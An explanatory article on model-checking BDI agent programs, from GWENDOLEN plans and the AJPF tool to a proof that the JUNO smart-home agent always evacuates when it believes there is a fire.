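# Verifying BDI agent programs: checking that an agent always reaches a required action such as evacuation

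## Agents programmed with beliefs, goals and plans, and what model checking is

A BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent program is software that decides what a larger system does next. It keeps a list of facts it currently treats as true and a list of goals, and it acts by choosing a plan, written beforehand by a programmer, that fits both. Researchers have used such programs to control satellites, unmanned aircraft and robots, often in places where no person could step in quickly. Whoever approves such a system therefore needs a way to check, before it goes into service, that the program will always take an action its designers require, such as getting people out of a burning house.

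One way to verify a BDI program is model checking, which automatically searches every way the program could run. It suits BDI programs because their reasons for acting can be inspected. Dennis and Fisher (2023) write in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* that engineers used to ask what a system does and when, but with a system that makes its own decisions, they must also ask why it makes them.

### Beliefs, goals and intentions

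Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, argued on engineering grounds for keeping an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separate. Their main example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for jobs such as modelling the wind and ordering the landings. Such a system needs beliefs because no single reading reveals the whole situation. Wind data, for example, arrive only from some aircraft, at certain places and times, so the program has to store what it has learned and keep it up to date. The system needs desires, which most agent programming languages call goals, because it has objectives to meet, and these may conflict.

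An intention is a stored commitment that lets an agent avoid two extremes. A program could recalculate its best course after every change in the world, but the world may change again during the calculation. It could also always carry out its first choice to the end, but it might then follow a plan that no longer works. The Sydney agent that chose the landing order kept to its sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could meet its assigned time. A shift in the wind alone did not make it reconsider the sequence. Rao and Georgeff took the underlying idea, that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires, from the philosopher Michael Bratman.

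BDI programs use psychological terms for fairly simple mechanisms. "The agent believes there is a fire" means that the program's belief base, its list of current facts, contains the entry *fire*. The entry may be false. Rao (1996) observed that working BDI systems tended to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures, because reasoning in the full logics of belief and desire was too complex. This simplification makes verification easier, since an agent's beliefs can be checked by looking them up in its data.

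### A plan, and the cycle that runs it

Programmers write BDI agents in agent programming languages, among them AgentSpeak, GOAL, CAN and GWENDOLEN. A GWENDOLEN plan has three parts, in the order *trigger : guard ← body*. The example below comes, slightly shortened, from Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. After an earthquake, one robot searches a grid of squares for a buried person and a second robot lifts rubble. This plan makes the searcher call the lifter:

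```
+found : { B at(X,Y) } <- send(lifter, human(X,Y)),
                          +sent(lifter, human(X,Y));
```

The trigger, `+found`, is the event of gaining the belief *found*. The guard, in braces, restricts the plan to times when the agent has a belief about its own position. The capital letters are variables, which the program fills in from that belief. The body lists the steps. The first is an action, which the agent passes to other software, and the second adds a belief recording that the agent has sent the message. A trigger can also be the event of gaining a goal. For example, `+!leave` is the event of the searcher gaining the goal of being able to leave. The searcher then keeps trying the plans for that goal until it holds the belief *leave*.

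The agent runs in a loop called the reasoning cycle, which *Gwendolen* (Dennis and Farwer, 2008) defines in six stages. The agent selects one of its current intentions. It collects the plans whose trigger and guard fit, and picks one of them, by default the first on the list. It carries out the next step of that intention. Then it takes in new perceptions and messages, turns the messages into events to react to, and begins again.

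Two details of the cycle affect whether and when an agent takes a required action. When an agent perceives something, GWENDOLEN creates an intention to add the belief, and that intention waits its turn, so there is a short delay between the sensor's report and the belief. If no plan fits a goal, GWENDOLEN raises a "problem" event that another plan can catch, but if no plan fits a new belief, it substitutes an empty plan and the agent carries on. For example, if the searcher acquired the belief *found* while it had no belief about its own position, the guard would fail, the lifter would receive no message, and the program would keep running with no sign of an error. A programmer can easily overlook this case when reading a long list of plans.

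### Between the sensors and the controls

The agent is only one layer of a machine. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a common arrangement with hardware at the bottom, continuous control in the middle and the agent on top. In an unmanned aircraft, the control layer is an autopilot, which can fly to a given destination. The agent takes over the pilot's job of choosing the destination, and chooses a different one when a fault or other unexpected situation requires it.

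A satellite's control system works with statements such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3", but the agent needs only facts such as "a thruster is broken". Intermediate software compares the number with a threshold and passes the agent a fact that is either true or false. When the agent performs an action such as `move_to`, it triggers ordinary control code that drives the motors.

This division makes an exhaustive check feasible, because positions and pressures vary without limit, whereas a handful of true-or-false facts can combine in only so many ways. It also limits what a successful check can show. In the tutorial *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis say they can prove that a robot always tries to be safe, but not that it is safe. If someone set the pressure threshold wrongly, the agent can decide correctly given its beliefs and still lose the satellite. Fisher and colleagues defend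 the narrower guarantee by comparison with people, whom we regard as acting safely if they competently take the safest option they can see. The comparison is reasonable, but engineers still have to analyse the control layer mathematically and in simulation, and test the hardware in real conditions.

### Reading the formulas

To check a requirement automatically, one has to write it in a form that a program can process. Researchers usually use linear temporal logic, which describes runs, the sequences of states that a program passes through. Its two main symbols are □, "always", and ◇, "eventually". To describe an agent, they add operators for its beliefs and actions. B(x) means that x is in the agent's belief base, and D(x) means that the agent has attempted the action x. Three formulas about the rescue robots show how these combine.

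□(B(can_leave) ⇒ (B(found) ∨ B(area_empty)))

The formula means that whenever the searcher believes that it can leave, it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

◇B(free)

Eventually, the lifter believes that the person is free.

□(B(found) ⇒ ◇D(send))

Whenever the searcher believes it has found the person, it eventually attempts to send the message. A property of this form, □(B(trigger) ⇒ ◇D(action)), is a required-action property. With *fire* as the trigger and *evacuate* as the action, it becomes a rule for a smart home.

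Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, write A where the formula above has D. Their A(x) is true only while x is the last action to have changed the agent's surroundings, whereas D(x) stays true once x has been attempted, so the two can give different results when a trigger recurs. For the searcher's message, Dennis and colleagues used neither operator and instead checked that the searcher eventually *believes* it has sent the message, which is why the plan above records that it was sent.

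The first formula is a safety property, which requires that something never happens, in this case leaving without a reason. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable moment. The third is a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens. Only a complete run in which the message never comes violates it, because until then the searcher might still send the message. Requiring an agent to act therefore calls for a liveness property, but ◇ alone sets no deadline. An agent that calls for help after ten thousand turns of its cycle satisfies the formula just as well as one that calls at once.

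Liveness is also awkward because the agent may not control whether something eventually happens. Dennis and colleagues considered a lifter that keeps removing rubble until its sensors report the area clear. They could not verify that it would eventually believe the person to be free, since the sensors might never make that report. But they could verify that a lifter which believes it knows where the person is will eventually either intend to free them or believe they are already free. For the same reason, the right-hand side of a required-action property is an attempt rather than a result.

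Claims about what an agent achieves need assumptions about the world. To show that the searcher really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues combined what they had checked about its reasoning with three premises: the sensors are accurate, the motors work, and the person stays put. Without the third premise the proof fails, because the searcher and the person might never occupy the same square. That premise is not certain to hold in an earthquake, but it is stated explicitly, so a reader can object to it.

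### Testing, proof and model checking

All the methods below check a program against a stated requirement, which Dennis and Fisher call verification. Validation is their term for checking whether the requirement captures what people need, and verification is of little use if it doesn't.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and watching what it does. It is fast, but it covers only the runs that someone tried. It is even weaker for checking liveness, because an action that has not happened when the test ends might have happened if the program had kept running.

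Theorem proving derives the requirement from a logical description of the system. A proof can cover unlimited ranges of values, but it usually requires an expert, and software can automate only part of it.

Model checking explores all the states that a finite description of the system can reach. The tool searches for a run that violates the requirement. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample, which the programmer can follow step by step to see what went wrong. If it has searched everything and found none, the requirement holds for that description. No specialist has to guide the search, but it can take a lot of computing time and memory because the number of states tends to grow exponentially with the size of the system.

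Ordinary model checking examines a model of the program, which may differ from the program in ways that affect the result. Program model checking runs the program itself. For Java programs, a tool called Java PathFinder does this with a special version of the software that executes Java code. It can return to any point where the run might have continued differently and try the alternative. This is typically much slower than checking a model, and it still requires some modelling, because an agent that should react to a buried person needs input indicating that one is there. In the rescue study, the checker chose at random whether the searcher saw a person each time it consulted its sensors. This substitute for the outside world is called the verification environment, and a result holds only for the inputs it can produce.

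### From AgentSpeak to AJPF

The first practical attempts started from AgentSpeak, a language Rao defined in 1996 to narrow the gap between BDI theory and working systems. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2006) automatically translated AgentSpeak programs into the input language of Spin, an established model checker, or into Java for Java PathFinder. Both routes required a finite system, so they devised a restricted version of AgentSpeak in which users had to declare limits in advance, such as the number of beliefs, waiting events and stored messages an agent could have at once. In the Spin version, the whole verification stopped if an agent exceeded a limit. Spin's language also had no text strings, so the translator replaced every name in the program with a number.

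The translation worked, but only for one language. Each further language would have needed its own encoding of beliefs, goals and plans, which Dennis and colleagues describe as tedious and error-prone. They instead built the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a kit of Java components for building interpreters, the programs that execute agent code. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends Java PathFinder to check temporal formulas about the beliefs, goals, intentions and actions of any agent that runs on such an interpreter. Together, AIL and AJPF make up the MCAPL framework. The team wrote an interpreter for GOAL in about two weeks and one for a smaller language, SAAPL, in about one week. They could then check a system whose agents were written in three different languages.

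Dennis and Farwer built GWENDOLEN, the third of those languages, to try out the AIL and did not intend it for programming real systems. Within a few years, Dennis, Fisher and their collaborators were writing satellite controllers in a variant of it. *The MCAPL Framework including the Agent Infrastructure Layer and Agent Java Pathfinder* (Dennis, 2018) lists GWENDOLEN and that variant among the framework's main languages.

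The design has two drawbacks, which Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. AJPF executes the agent program through an interpreter, so its verdict is reliable only to the extent that the interpreter implements the language faithfully. For GOAL, they thought a proof of equivalence was feasible but did not carry one out. AJPF is also slow, partly because Java PathFinder is slow and partly because the agent layer adds more work.

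## How the model checker searches every run: a robot that must stop for an obstacle

A robot controller with only two plans is enough to show how a model checker works. Louise Dennis describes one in a later paper that shares the title *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. If the agent believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. The requirement is that an agent which believes there is an obstacle will try to stop:

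□(B(obstacle) ⇒ ◇D(stop))

Dennis gives the plans in words. In GWENDOLEN, a programmer could write them as two plans for one goal, here the goal of having arrived somewhere:

```
+!arrived : { B path }     <- follow;
+!arrived : { B obstacle } <- stop;
```

Both plans serve the same goal, so the agent must choose between them whenever both guards hold. GWENDOLEN takes the plan that comes first in the program, though some other agent languages allow either. The agent keeps choosing between the plans until it believes it has arrived.

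Suppose first that the sensors give a single reading that never changes and that the robot never arrives. The program then has four possible runs.

| The robot perceives | Path plan first | Obstacle plan first |
|---|---|---|
| neither | no plan fits | no plan fits |
| an obstacle only | stops | stops |
| a path only | follows the path | follows the path |
| an obstacle and a path | follows the path | stops |

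The order of the plans matters only in the last row. Someone who tested the robot with an obstacle, and then with a clear path, would see both versions behave correctly. According to Dennis, this is typical of the errors she and her colleagues find by model checking. The programmer has given the wrong priorities for a situation in which several things happen at once.

### Looking for a run that breaks the rule

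A model checker tries to find a run that violates the requirement, so it starts by negating the formula:

◇(B(obstacle) ∧ □¬D(stop))

In words, at some point the agent believes there is an obstacle, and from then on D(stop) is never true. A run like this is endless, so no program can read it to the end. Model checkers therefore use a Büchi automaton, a small diagram of states and moves that reads a run one program state at a time. It accepts an endless run if it can pass through a marked state infinitely often.

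Two states are enough for this formula. Call them *waiting* and *overdue*, where *overdue* is the marked one.

- The automaton starts in *waiting* and may stay there whatever the program does.
- It may move from *waiting* to *overdue* when the agent believes there is an obstacle and D(stop) is false.
- It may stay in *overdue* only while D(stop) remains false. Once D(stop) is true, it has no move left, and that line of search ends.

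The search has to try both options in *waiting*, because the robot might stop properly for nine obstacles and ignore the tenth.

The checker now runs the program and the automaton side by side and keeps track of the pairs of states they reach. Take the program with the path plan first, in the run where the robot perceives both an obstacle and a path. The program passes through three states:

- *start*: the agent has no beliefs and has done nothing.
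- *seen*: it believes there is an obstacle and a path, but has not acted yet.
- *moving*: it has the same beliefs, and its last action was to follow the path.

From *moving*, the agent chooses to follow the path again, which returns it to the same state. The checker can therefore go from (*start*, *waiting*) to (*seen*, *overdue*), then to (*moving*, *overdue*), and then to (*moving*, *overdue*) again. This last step is a loop through the marked state. Repeating it forever gives a run in which the robot believes there is an obstacle but never tries to stop.

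The counterexample consists of the steps leading into the loop and the loop itself. A programmer reading it can see that the agent had both beliefs and chose `follow`, and can correct the program by swapping the two plans.

When the obstacle plan comes first, *seen* leads to a state in which the last action was `stop`. D(stop) is true in that state, so the pair (*seen*, *overdue*) has no successor. The program still loops because the robot keeps stopping, but the automaton can only be in *waiting*, which is not marked. The same is true of the run with only an obstacle. In the two runs without an obstacle, the automaton never leaves *waiting*. No reachable loop passes through *overdue*, so the property holds.

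The method also works when the readings change. Suppose the robot gets a new, arbitrary reading after each action and updates its beliefs before it chooses again. There are now infinitely many possible sequences of readings, but after the first reading the program can be in only twelve states: four combinations of beliefs, times three possibilities for the last action (none, `follow` or `stop`). Because the number of states is finite, if any run violates the requirement, then so does some run that eventually repeats a loop of states, and the checker can find that run. The corrected program still passes, because its next action after gaining the belief *obstacle* is always `stop`.

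### Running the search on real code

AJPF generates the states itself by running the agent program and its interpreter on Java PathFinder's virtual machine, which can go back and try alternatives. Java PathFinder numbers each new state. When it reaches a state equivalent to an earlier one, it goes back to the most recent choice that still has untried options.

Dennis (2024) prints the log of such a search in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*. The program has two agents, one holding a block and the other a flag, and each puts down what it holds. The search goes forward to state 7, returns to state 4, takes the other option there and reaches a new state, 8. Its next step leads to state 6, which it has already visited, so it turns back. The whole search covers 31 states in five seconds.

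An agent program rarely makes random choices of its own. Dennis attributes the branching to the order in which several agents act and to the perceptions and messages that reach them. With a single robot, only the perceptions matter. In the simplest kind of verification environment, the programmer writes a random true-or-false choice for each perception, and Java PathFinder branches on each choice. For the obstacle and the path, this produces the four combinations in the table.

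By default, new perceptions arrive only after the agent has acted. Dennis considers this fairly safe if the agent reasons much faster than its surroundings change. The action does not affect the new perceptions, so a robot that follows a path may immediately perceive that there is no path. This avoids any assumption that the motors and sensors work. However, twenty independent perceptions would give more than a million combinations to check after every action, so researchers often exclude some, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once.

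Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, explain how AJPF looks up the agent's beliefs. AJPF uses two Java virtual machines. Java PathFinder's machine executes the agents, while the ordinary machine, which is much faster, stores the graph of numbered states and runs the automaton search. The MCAPL Project's *mcapl/mcapl* repository keeps the classes for the two machines in separate folders.

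For every belief or action in the property, AJPF creates a small object inside Java PathFinder's machine. The object for B(obstacle) searches the robot's beliefs for *obstacle* and stores the answer as true or false. The ordinary machine reads only that answer. In GWENDOLEN, B(obstacle) is also true if the belief follows from the programmer's reasoning rules. For example, given a rule that any person ahead is an obstacle, the belief *person_ahead* is enough.

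When a check fails, AJPF prints the path on which it failed. Dennis asked it to prove that the agent with the flag would eventually believe it was holding the block. This is false, because the agent picks up the block only if the other agent puts it down before the flag is on the ground. AJPF returned a path from state 0 to state 6, pairing each program state with a state of the automaton. The tool can also record which option it took at each choice. The programmer can paste that list into a file and run the program through the same events without the model checker.

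### What D(stop) means in AJPF

AJPF's property files use D for the operator that the papers write as A. According to Dennis's manual, D(stop) is true only while this agent's `stop` is the last action that changed the environment.

Suppose a robot running the faulty program with the path plan first perceives only an obstacle and stops. From then on, it perceives both an obstacle and a path at every reading, and it follows the path forever. If D(stop) stayed true after the first stop, this run would satisfy the rule. Under AJPF's definition, D(stop) becomes false as soon as the robot moves off, so the run violates the rule. AJPF's definition is better for a robot that may meet more than one obstacle.

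The rule is still fairly weak. A robot that faced the same obstacle throughout and kept alternating between stopping and driving on would satisfy it, because the robot would always try to stop again later. To rule this out, a programmer would need another property about when the robot may move.

The result can also depend on how often AJPF updates its model. It normally does this once per reasoning cycle, but users can reduce the number of states by having it update only where the search branches. Dennis warns that the agent may then form an intention and carry it out before the next update, so that AJPF never records the intention. AJPF could miss D(stop) in the same way if the robot stopped and then acted again between two updates.

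### How long a check takes

In their 2011 paper on AJPF, Dennis and colleagues checked several properties of one program, in which three agents could bid for a task. AJPF needed 152 states to show that the first agent eventually believed the goal achieved. It needed 281 to show that whenever the second agent has the goal, it eventually takes the action, a property with the same form as the robot's. This is partly because AJPF can abandon a branch once a simple "eventually" property has come true, since nothing later can undo it. With a required-action property, the trigger may recur, so the search has to continue.

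A few hundred states is tiny for model checking, but AJPF spends a long time on each one. Dennis and colleagues compared it with the older translations of AgentSpeak, using two robots that collect and burn rubbish on a five-by-five grid. Spin checked 333,413 states in 65 seconds. The earlier translation into Java took 18 hours for 236,946 states, and AJPF took nine hours for 23,655. AJPF visited about a fourteenth as many states as Spin and took about 500 times as long.

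Java PathFinder had changed between the two Java experiments, so the improvement from 18 hours to nine is hard to interpret. The gap to Spin is too large for such changes to explain. In a 2023 sample run in Dennis's manual, AJPF covered 2,055 states in 14 seconds and executed about 117 million Java instructions, an average of some 57,000 to get from one state to the next.

The MCAPL developers have mostly tried to keep the number of states down. They group internal steps of the interpreter that can't affect other agents, so that the search doesn't branch in the middle of them. They also tell Java PathFinder to ignore data such as counters when it compares states. Otherwise, a count of completed cycles would make *moving* look like a new state each time, and the search would never detect the loop in the robot's counterexample. A programmer can cause the same problem by having the agent store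 an ever-growing number as a belief. Dennis advises users to suspect an infinite branch and stop the run if the search becomes very deep for no apparent reason.

### Passing the model to Spin or PRISM

AJPF spends most of its time building the graph of program states and very little searching it for a loop. This suggests building the graph once and giving it to another model checker. Dennis and colleagues added this option and tested it with six properties of increasing complexity on an agent that assigns positions to four satellites.

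Exporting to Spin saved almost no time when checking a single property. AJPF alone took 11 minutes 20 seconds for the simplest property, and AJPF with Spin took one second longer. For the fifth property, AJPF alone took 22 minutes 14 seconds and AJPF with Spin took 22 minutes 10 seconds. Spin itself never took more than 24 seconds. The sixth property was too complex for AJPF alone, which ran out of stack memory while building the automaton, but AJPF with Spin checked it in under 23 minutes.

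The saving comes from reusing one model for several properties. AJPF needed about 80 minutes to check the first five properties separately. Based on the same figures, building one model that records every belief they mention, and then checking all five in Spin, would take about 23 minutes. The drawback is that the exported model has to be complete, so AJPF can no longer abandon a branch early because of the property. If the system needs certification, the regulator may also want evidence that Spin is reliable, in addition to AJPF. However, Dennis and colleagues concede that they have much less assurance that AJPF's own search is correct than they have for Spin's, which has had decades of development.

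PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance, can calculate the probability that a property holds, rather than just reporting whether it holds. Dennis gives the example of a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a moving person and leaves once it has found them. The robot has a 35% chance of ever checking the last square. The probability that it finds the person is 1, even though there is an endless run in which the two keep missing each other. An ordinary model checker would report that run as a counterexample, but PRISM takes into account that its probability is zero.

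A second example is closer to the robot's rule. A building may collapse on a person, and the robot should help anyone injured, but it stops searching when it reaches the corner of the grid. PRISM calculates an 88% probability that the robot eventually helps any injured person. The accuracy of this figure depends on the programmer's estimates of how likely the person's movements and the collapse are.

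The trigger in this example is an injury that is perceptible in the environment, whether or not the robot has noticed it. Dennis and colleagues also used a trigger in the environment, an approaching collision, for an unmanned aircraft with a radar that is 90% reliable. A run in which the radar misses the collision and the aircraft does not evade therefore counts as a failure. If the trigger had been the aircraft's *belief* that a collision was approaching, that run would have satisfied the rule, because the aircraft would have had to evade only if it held that belief.

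### When the obstacle never appears

An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. In a run without obstacles, the robot's rule therefore holds whatever the robot does, as it should. But if the agent never believes there is an obstacle in *any* run, the check passes vacuously, meaning that it would succeed even for a program with no plan for stopping.

A programmer can easily make this mistake by leaving the obstacle out of the verification environment, or by calling it *obstacle* in the property and *obstruction* in the program. In either case, AJPF prints the same "no errors detected" as it does for a correct robot.

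A second check can expose the problem:

□¬B(obstacle)

This formula means that the agent never believes there is an obstacle. The programmer wants the check to fail and produce a counterexample, which is a run where the belief does occur. If the check passes, the trigger never happens and the earlier result is worthless. Checking ◇B(obstacle) instead would not help, because that formula fails if even one run has no obstacle.

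The first exercise in Dennis's manual has this form. In it, AJPF proves that a medic agent never believes *bad*. The rule "whenever the medic believes *bad*, it eventually calls for help" would therefore also pass, as would the same rule with any other action.

Even when □¬B(obstacle) fails as it should, the robot may not have faced the case that matters. Suppose the verification environment supplies obstacles and paths, but never both at once. The faulty program, with the path plan first, now passes the main check, because it stops whenever it perceives an obstacle alone. The second check gives no warning either, since the agent does sometimes believe there is an obstacle. What the programmer needs is a check that the two beliefs never occur together:

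□¬(B(obstacle) ∧ B(path))

AJPF accepts "not" only directly in front of a belief, goal or similar term, so in a property file the formula becomes `[] (~B(robot, obstacle) || ~B(robot, path))`. If this check passes, the environment never leads the robot to hold both beliefs at once, which is the only case in which the order of the plans matters.

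## The smart home that evacuates in a fire: the property and its proof

The rule that a smart home must evacuate if it believes there is a fire comes from a case study in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen, Lindner and Fisher, 2021). The paper is mainly about agents whose ethical priorities can change with their circumstances. For example, people usually need to see in the evening but not after they have gone to bed, so the value of a lit room depends on the time. If a household can adjust such values, someone has to check that no combination of them stops the house from evacuating when it believes there is a fire.

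The agent, JUNO, has beliefs and goals but, unlike a GWENDOLEN program, no library of written plans. It works out what each available action would cause, and a separate component, HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), determines which actions are ethically acceptable. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel presented HERA in 2017. JUNO puts HERA inside a BDI-style reasoning cycle, which Dennis and her co-authors built in the MCAPL framework so that AJPF could check it.

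### A household with changing priorities

JUNO can turn on the lights, turn on a games console, evacuate the house or do nothing. The console comes from a 2018 poster by the same four people, *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018). In the poster's scenario, it is nearly Christmas, a mother has not yet wrapped her presents, and a video game would keep her child quiet. The house could turn on the game, with or without reminding the mother about the presents, or do nothing. HERA's utilitarian reasoner chose the game alone, because the mother would then watch her favourite television show, which had a higher utility than wrapping. Its Kantian reasoner chose the game with the reminder, because the child would benefit from the presents.

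The 2021 version added the fire, the lights and a set of contexts to the poster's example. A context consists of a guard, which is a logical formula that is true when the context applies, and an update, which lists what should then change in the agent's ethical model.

| Context | What changes |
|---|---|
| Day | People can see without the lights |
| Night, with people awake | People need the lights to see, and being able to see has value; playing games benefits the children |
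| Fire | There is danger in the house; the small cost of leaving it drops to zero |
| A parent wants to watch television | Making this possible becomes a goal; quiet children have value |
| A parent wants to wrap presents | Making this possible becomes a goal; quiet children have value |

The agent also knows that children who are playing games are quiet.

Several contexts can apply at once, as when a fire starts at night. Dennis and colleagues therefore require two contexts that can coincide never to give different values to the same item. For example, the fire context sets the cost of leaving to zero, so a snowstorm context could not set it to five. With this requirement, the agent gets the same model whatever order it applies the updates in. The requirement also excludes the hard cases, where two contexts conflict, which Dennis and colleagues leave to future work.

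### One turn of JUNO's cycle

JUNO repeats six steps.

1. It takes in new perceptions as beliefs, and deletes beliefs from earlier perceptions that no longer hold.
2. It applies inference rules, which can add further beliefs.
3. It rebuilds its ethical model for the contexts that now apply.
4. It passes the model to HERA, gets back the set of permissible actions and selects one. If the set is empty, it selects a default action of doing nothing.
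5. It carries out the selected action.
6. It applies a second set of rules, which can delete beliefs that the action has dealt with.

The rules in steps 2 and 6 give the agent a simple memory. For example, a rule in step 2 could add the belief that the agent needs to remind someone, and a rule in step 6 could delete that belief once the agent has done so.

In step 3, JUNO goes back to a default model and applies every context whose guard is true. It does not edit the model from the previous turn because an update can add goals and background facts but cannot remove them. For example, the day context adds the fact that people can see. If JUNO applied the night context on top of the daytime model, that fact would still be there, and the agent would have no reason to turn on the lights.

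The order of the steps guarantees that, apart from doing nothing by default, JUNO never carries out an action that HERA has not judged permissible in that turn. This holds whatever the contexts contain. It does not yet guarantee an evacuation, because it does not determine which permissible action JUNO carries out.

### The utilitarian agent

The model that HERA receives lists the possible actions, the background facts and the possible consequences. A set of "mechanisms" connects them, such as

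can_see := day ∨ lights_on

which means that people can see if it is day or the lights are on. Each consequence also has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. For each action, the utilitarian reasoner works out everything that would be true if the agent took it and adds up the utilities. An action is permissible if no alternative has a higher total.

In one of their examples, Dennis and colleagues assign a utility of 50 to safety, 10 to being able to see and −1 to using electricity. Suppose that leaving the house when there is no fire has a utility of −1, that people can find their way out in the dark, and that they are safe if they have left or there is no danger. The totals are then as follows.

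| Situation | Do nothing | Turn on the lights | Evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no fire | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| Evening, no fire | 50 | 59 | 49 |
| Day, fire | 10 | 9 | 60 |
| Evening, fire | 0 | 9 | 50 |

The highest total in each row matches the behaviour that Dennis and colleagues report. The utilitarian agent does nothing on a normal day, turns on the lights in the evening and evacuates in a fire. It also turns on the console if the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents, unless there is a fire.

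The agent evacuates because safety has a much larger value than anything else, not because the utilitarian principle itself gives fire priority. If a parent raised the value of quiet children to 55, then in a daytime fire, with noisy children and a parent who wants to watch television, turning on the video game console would score 65 and evacuating would score 60. The agent would therefore turn on the console instead of evacuating the house. The parent might never notice the problem in ordinary use, because it appears only when there is a fire, the children are noisy and the parent wants to watch television.

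### The Kantian agent

HERA's second reasoner implements a principle of Kant's: one may not use a person merely as a means to an end. To apply it, the model also records whom each action or consequence affects, and whether the effect is good or bad. A person is a *means* if the action achieves its goal through some consequence that affects them, for better or worse. A person is an *end* if one of the action's goals affects them for the better. The action is permissible if

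∀p. means(p) ⇒ end(p)

That is, everyone whom the action uses as a means must also benefit from one of its goals.

The definition depends on causation, and HERA treats one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Turning on the console makes the children play, which keeps them quiet and lets the parent do something else, so the children are a means. If the parent is wrapping presents, the children benefit from the goal, so they are also an end and the reasoner permits turning on the console. The reasoner forbids it if the parent is watching television, because the children don't benefit from that goal. This holds even in the evening, when playing games is good for them, because the principle requires the benefit to come from the goal itself, not from a step towards it.

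In the original HERA, users had to list the goals of each action. Dennis and colleagues soon found this difficult, because it requires a good grasp of the causal chains. In JUNO, users list goals only for the system as a whole, and the agent treats a listed goal as a goal of any action that causes it. Safety is on the list, and in a fire people are safe only if they leave, so safety becomes a goal of evacuating. Because the residents benefit from this goal, the Kantian reasoner permits evacuating them.

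But the Kantian principle also permits leaving people in the house, because doing nothing uses nobody as a means. The principle can only rule out actions, not recommend one. Dennis and colleagues note that on a quiet evening, an agent using it alone is as likely to empty the house as to turn on the lights. For testing, they reused the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the permitted actions. The "Kantian agent" in their results therefore uses the Kantian reasoner to remove options and the utilitarian one to pick the best of those that remain.

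The fire result for that agent therefore still depends on its utilities. The Kantian part only has to leave evacuation on the list, and the utilities must rank it above staying put. If a parent raised the value of quiet to 55, the Kantian agent would still evacuate when the parent wanted only to watch television, because turning on the console would be vetoed. If the parent were wrapping presents, the agent would turn on the console instead of evacuating.

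### The property and the check

The requirement is that in the case of a fire, the agent will evacuate the house:

□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))

Dennis and colleagues chose this required-action property as a simple example of a rule that should hold whatever a household prefers. They point out that users may want to change an agent's values, perhaps because their attitude to screen time changes, and that trial and error is a reasonable way to test many such changes. Users cannot reasonably find out this way whether the house still evacuates. Some constraints also come from the law or from society rather than the user. In the slides for the talk *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) calls checks of this kind "sanity checking" and gives overriding safety concerns and legal constraints as examples.

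To verify the property, Dennis and colleagues varied the truth of the guards on both the contexts and the inference rules in step 2. AJPF then explored every combination of contexts and every sequence in which they could change. If the six facts (night, people being awake, fire, noise, television and presents) varied independently, each turn would have 64 possible combinations, 32 of them with a fire, and any combination could follow any other. Because the fire guard also varies, some runs include a fire, so the property does not hold merely because its trigger never occurs.

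AJPF proved the property automatically for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent. Dennis and colleagues do not report the number of states or the running time, so the case study gives little indication of how well the method would scale to a house with fifty contexts. They describe the system as a proof of concept. The MCAPL Project includes the code in its public software, so others can repeat the check, although Dennis lists JUNO in her 2024 manual without documenting it.

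The proof applies to one set of values, so someone has to run the check again if a user edits them. In the example of the exasperated parent, the check would fail, and AJPF would return a run in which the fire, the noise and the television programme coincide. Dennis and colleagues think model checking is particularly attractive for household users because the counterexample shows them the situation in which their change causes trouble.

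The result also does not carry over to other ethical principles. Dennis and Fisher (2024), looking back on JUNO in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe the aim as showing that the house evacuates day or night, whatever else is true in the background. They report that a version using a third principle, double effect, failed to evacuate.

### If the fire disappears again

A smoke detector may report a fire once and then stop, because the smoke has cleared or the detector has melted. The property still requires an evacuation, since the agent once believed there was a fire. An agent that forgot about the fire and so never evacuated would violate the property.

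The order of JUNO's steps prevents this. Suppose the belief *fire* appears in step 1. The agent does not consult its sensors again until step 1 of the next turn, and the inference rules in step 2 can only add beliefs, so the belief is still there when the agent applies the fire context in step 3 and selects an action in step 4. If evacuation wins in every combination of contexts that includes a fire, the agent selects it and carries it out in step 5. D(evacuate) is then true, which satisfies the "eventually". If the detector reports nothing in the next turn, the agent drops the belief, but it has already carried out the evacuation.

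If the detector keeps reporting a fire, the same argument applies to each turn, so the result holds whether D(evacuate) stays true after the first attempt or, as in AJPF, is true only while evacuation is the latest action.

The argument also reduces a question about endless runs to whether, in a single turn, any combination of contexts that includes a fire leads the agent to select something other than evacuation. Because JUNO rebuilds its model from the default every turn, earlier turns can affect the choice only through beliefs that the agent inferred then and has not yet deleted, such as an unfulfilled obligation. If one of those beliefs activated a context in which something else outweighed safety, the order of events would matter. AJPF covers this possibility because it searches sequences of contexts as well as combinations.

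### Agents that juggle several intentions

JUNO makes a new decision in every turn and carries it out at once, so it never has half-finished intentions waiting. Most BDI agents do, and the argument above doesn't work for them, because they may decide to evacuate and then do something else first.

A GWENDOLEN programmer might write the fire rule as a single plan:

```
+fire : { True } <- evacuate;
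```

The agent needs one turn of its cycle to add the belief *fire* and a later one to find this plan and carry out its first step. In between, it may work on other intentions. The guard `True` always holds, so the plan still applies if the agent deletes the belief before looking for a plan. With the guard `{ B fire }`, the plan would not apply in that case, and the agent would abandon its response to the fire without evacuating anyone.

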